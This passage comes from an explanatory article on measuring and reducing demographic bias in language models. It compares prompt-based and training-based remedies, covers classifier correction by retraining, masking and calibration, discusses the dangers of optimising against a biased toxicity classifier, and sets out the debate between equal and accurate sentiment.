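| Removing the direction from five layers | 42.5% |
| Removing the direction from one layer | 35.0% |

A change with no systematic effect would lower the preference in about half the runs, so only editing clearly did better than chance. That result slightly overstates BiasEdit's effectiveness, because its training examples came from StereoSet, the benchmark used in the test.

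Chand and colleagues also combined stereotype preference *SS* with *LMS*, the percentage of cases in which the model prefers a meaningful sentence to an unrelated one:

$$\text{combined score}=LMS\times\frac{\min(SS,\,100-SS)}{50}$$

This score improved significantly for the targeted bias in only 20.6% of the 160 runs. It got significantly worse in 31.5% of the checks on other kinds of bias. A developer who edits a model to treat nationalities equally should therefore also retest it for religious and racial bias. The evidence is weakest for religion, which had only 78 test items.

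### Asking the model to be fair

The easiest remedy to apply is an instruction in the prompt. *BiasFreeBench* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2025) used BBQ questions that have no right answer to compare four kinds of prompt with four kinds of training. The table shows the percentage of answers that avoided the stereotype.

| Remedy | Llama 3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4 | 44.3 | 46.9 |
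| Warn the model about bias | 52.6 | 46.7 | 56.5 |
| Ask it to check and revise its answer | 82.7 | 58.4 | 79.2 |
| Have it rewrite the question first | 95.5 | 80.7 | 92.2 |
| Ask for step-by-step reasoning | 82.8 | 87.2 | 92.5 |
| Train it to prefer unstereotyped answers | 58.6 | 43.4 | Not tested |
| Subtract a "bias vector" from its weights | 82.8 | 64.6 | Not tested |

Prompts did better than training overall, but the comparison favours prompts. The trained models mostly learned from StereoSet and then had to generalise to a different kind of question, while prompts could address the test task directly. Subtracting a bias vector worked fairly well but cut Llama's BoolQ accuracy by 22.6 points. In long conversations, rewriting the question helped much less, partly because it sometimes changed the question's meaning.

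The measure is also lenient, because it counts an answer as free of bias if it names the person who goes against the stereotype, although the question gives no reason to choose either person. A model that picked one of the two at random would score about 50%, and one that always reversed the stereotype would score 100%. A sentiment measure with the same flaw would count a remedy as successful even if it only reversed the sentiment gap between groups.

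### Correcting the classifier

If the classifier reacts to the group's name, there are three common ways to correct it: retraining, masking and calibration.

Retraining is meant to break the link between the name and the label. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) explains that toxicity classifiers often flag harmless sentences containing "gay", and that researchers have linked this to how often the word occurs in toxic training examples. The remedy is to add labelled examples until the proportion of each label is the same for every group. For the film classifier, a developer could add equal numbers of positive and negative sentences about Afghanistan and France. The classifier would also need a neutral label.

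Díaz and colleagues retrained a simple classifier without tweets about age. A pretrained classifier is harder to repair, because the associations it learned in pretraining may persist in sentences unlike the new training examples.

Masking replaces names and group terms before the classifier scores a text. Both versions of the film sentence become "This film was filmed in [COUNTRY]", so they must get the same score. A gap of zero on such pairs is therefore not evidence that a masked classifier is accurate.

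Masking can also remove real meaning, as with the man whose neighbours shunned him for being Muslim. This is a bigger problem in a permanent correction than in a one-off check, because a classifier that moderates comments or measures prejudice has to take into account who a remark is about. Masking is safer for product reviews, where opinions rarely depend on anyone's nationality.

Calibration adjusts a classifier's scores for each group, without changing the classifier itself, so that the scores match human labels equally well across groups. For example, a developer could require a more negative score before labelling a text about group A negative, so that the false positive rate for A falls from 15% to 8%, the rate for group B. The classifier will then miss more texts about A that are negative. The developer also needs labelled texts for each group.

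A single adjustment per group may not be enough. On the scale of log odds, which classifiers of this kind use internally, the film classifier's scores for France and Afghanistan differ by

$$\ln\frac{0.89}{0.11}-\ln\frac{0.08}{0.92}\approx 4.5$$

A correction for demographic bias has to depend on the sentence as well as the group, because the name has most influence when the rest of the sentence is neutral. Adding 4.5 to the log odds of every text about Afghanistan would correct the film sentence, but it could also cause errors elsewhere. If the classifier rightly gives "The hotel in Afghanistan was terrible" a 0.02 probability of being positive, the same adjustment raises that probability to about 0.66, and the complaint is classified as positive.

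Developers must also calibrate the scores against human labels rather than just shift them until every group has the same average. If a model does write more harshly about one group, equalising the averages would hide the difference.

### When the target is a biased classifier

The most serious risk comes from training a model to improve a score that is itself biased. Return to the example in which the model's text favoured group A by 0.04 and the classifier added another 0.08 in A's favour. If training reduces the measured gap to zero, then

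$$0=(t_A-t_B)+0.08\quad\Rightarrow\quad t_A-t_B=-0.08$$

The model now writes less warmly about A than about B, and the real gap is twice as large as before, but the developer sees only that the measured gap has fallen from 0.12 to zero. A model can also reduce the measured gap by no longer naming the group, because the name then can't affect the classifier's score.

The best evidence that something like this happens comes from research on toxicity, meaning rude or disrespectful language. Welbl and colleagues tried to make a language model less toxic by filtering its training text, filtering its output and steering it. They measured toxicity with Google's Perspective classifier. With the strictest filtering of both training text and output, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations of a harmless opening was rated toxic fell from 44% to 1%.

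Human raters agreed that the remedies made the text less toxic. But after the strongest remedies, most of the texts that Perspective still scored as very likely toxic were harmless according to the raters. For the model with the most heavily filtered training text, 30.2% of the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Lowering the scores further would mostly train the model not to mention gay people.

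The filtered models also got worse at predicting text about certain groups. Before filtering, the model predicted sentences about male and female actors almost equally well. Afterwards, it did worse on both, especially those about women. Among ethnic groups, predictions worsened most for text about Hispanic Americans, which the original model had predicted best. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) reports that detoxification similarly steered models away from mentions of minorities and from African American English.

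A biased classifier can also report a gap where people find none. After strict filtering of the training text, Perspective detected toxicity in the replies to 22% of tweets in African American English and 14% of tweets in White-aligned English. When people rated 100 replies to each group of tweets, the average toxicity scores were 0.02 and 0.04 respectively, well within the margin of error. A developer who trained the model to close the 8-point gap would be correcting a difference that the raters did not find.

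Checks on fluency are unlikely to catch any of this. Welbl and colleagues prove that if an output filter accepts at least a share ε of a model's texts, the average loss per token on a text of *n* tokens can rise by at most

$$-\frac{\ln \varepsilon}{n}$$

A filter that accepts only 1% of texts changes the loss on a 100-token text by 0.046, against a typical loss of about 2.4 for their model. A filter could therefore block every text that mentions a female actor and barely change the loss.

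Each kind of failure needs its own independent check.

| What may have happened | What would reveal it |
|---|---|
| The text compensates for the classifier's bias | Human ratings with the group masked, or a classifier that played no part in training |
| The model avoids naming the group | A count of how often its texts name the group in the prompt |
| The model ignores the group | Ratings of how relevant its texts are to the prompt |
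| The model handles text about the group less well | The rise in loss on real text by and about each group |
| The bias remains inside the model | Tests on new tasks, with a probe as a first hint |

The last row reflects Mendelson and Belinkov's finding, cited by Gupta and colleagues, that removing a bias from a model's output can make the bias stronger in its internal representations.

Huang and colleagues' sentiment study passes several of these checks. The gap also shrank when measured by word count and by human raters, so the improvement is not just an artifact of Google's classifier. The study's relevance scores showed that one model wrote the same text about sheriffs and designers.

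### Equal sentiment or accurate sentiment

Researchers disagree about what these remedies should achieve. Huang and colleagues aim for the same distribution of sentiment whichever group the prompt names, allowing differences up to a limit that they suggest law or regulators might set. This rule is appealing because anyone can test it by swapping a word in the prompt.

Wang and colleagues object that the field has made equal treatment its default without justifying it. Of the 37 fairness benchmarks they reviewed, 32 reward a model for ignoring differences between groups. They wrote 16,000 new questions, half of which require the model to distinguish between groups. In one, the model must say which headgear a shop could forbid an interviewee to wear, given that US law protects a hijab but not a baseball cap. GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9B, which scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on two older benchmarks,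 rarely scored above 0.75 on the new ones.

Prompts that told models to be unbiased usually made matters worse. One model correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation, then changed its answer to "neither" when told to be fair. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences led them to draw distinctions where none were justified. *Bias Mitigation or Cultural Commonsense?* (2025) found that in Japanese, the more a prompt reduced social bias, the worse the models' knowledge of Japanese culture tended to become.

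*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) proposes that models may recognise the relevant differences but default to equal treatment because it is the simpler rule. When the researchers had models first identify any relevant difference and then decide, ten models did significantly better across four benchmarks. This suggests that some of the conflict between fairness and accuracy comes from how the request is phrased.

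For sentiment, the disagreement is easiest to see in Huang and colleagues' openings. "People from ___ are" invites a judgement of a whole population, and there is a strong case for equal sentiment whichever country fills the slot. The case is weaker for "I saw news about ___ today, and". Libya was in a civil war when they did the study and Iceland was not, so a model that wrote equally cheerful news about both would be less accurate. Their fairness score averages over both kinds of opening, so a model would have to get the news wrong to score zero.

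It would be better to set a separate target for each task. If a model summarises articles, its summaries should be as negative as the articles and no more so. The test is then whether the model adds the same amount of sentiment for both groups:

$$t^{\text{summary}}_A-t^{\text{source}}_A=t^{\text{summary}}_B-t^{\text{source}}_B$$

Supporters of equal sentiment can reasonably reply that accurate articles can still add up to a misleading picture. If newspapers cover a poor country only when disaster strikes, every report may be true, yet a model trained on them will associate the country mostly with disaster. This doesn't justify falsifying a summary of the news, but it is a reason to expect a story about an ordinary family to be equally warm whether the family lives in Tripoli or Reykjavik.
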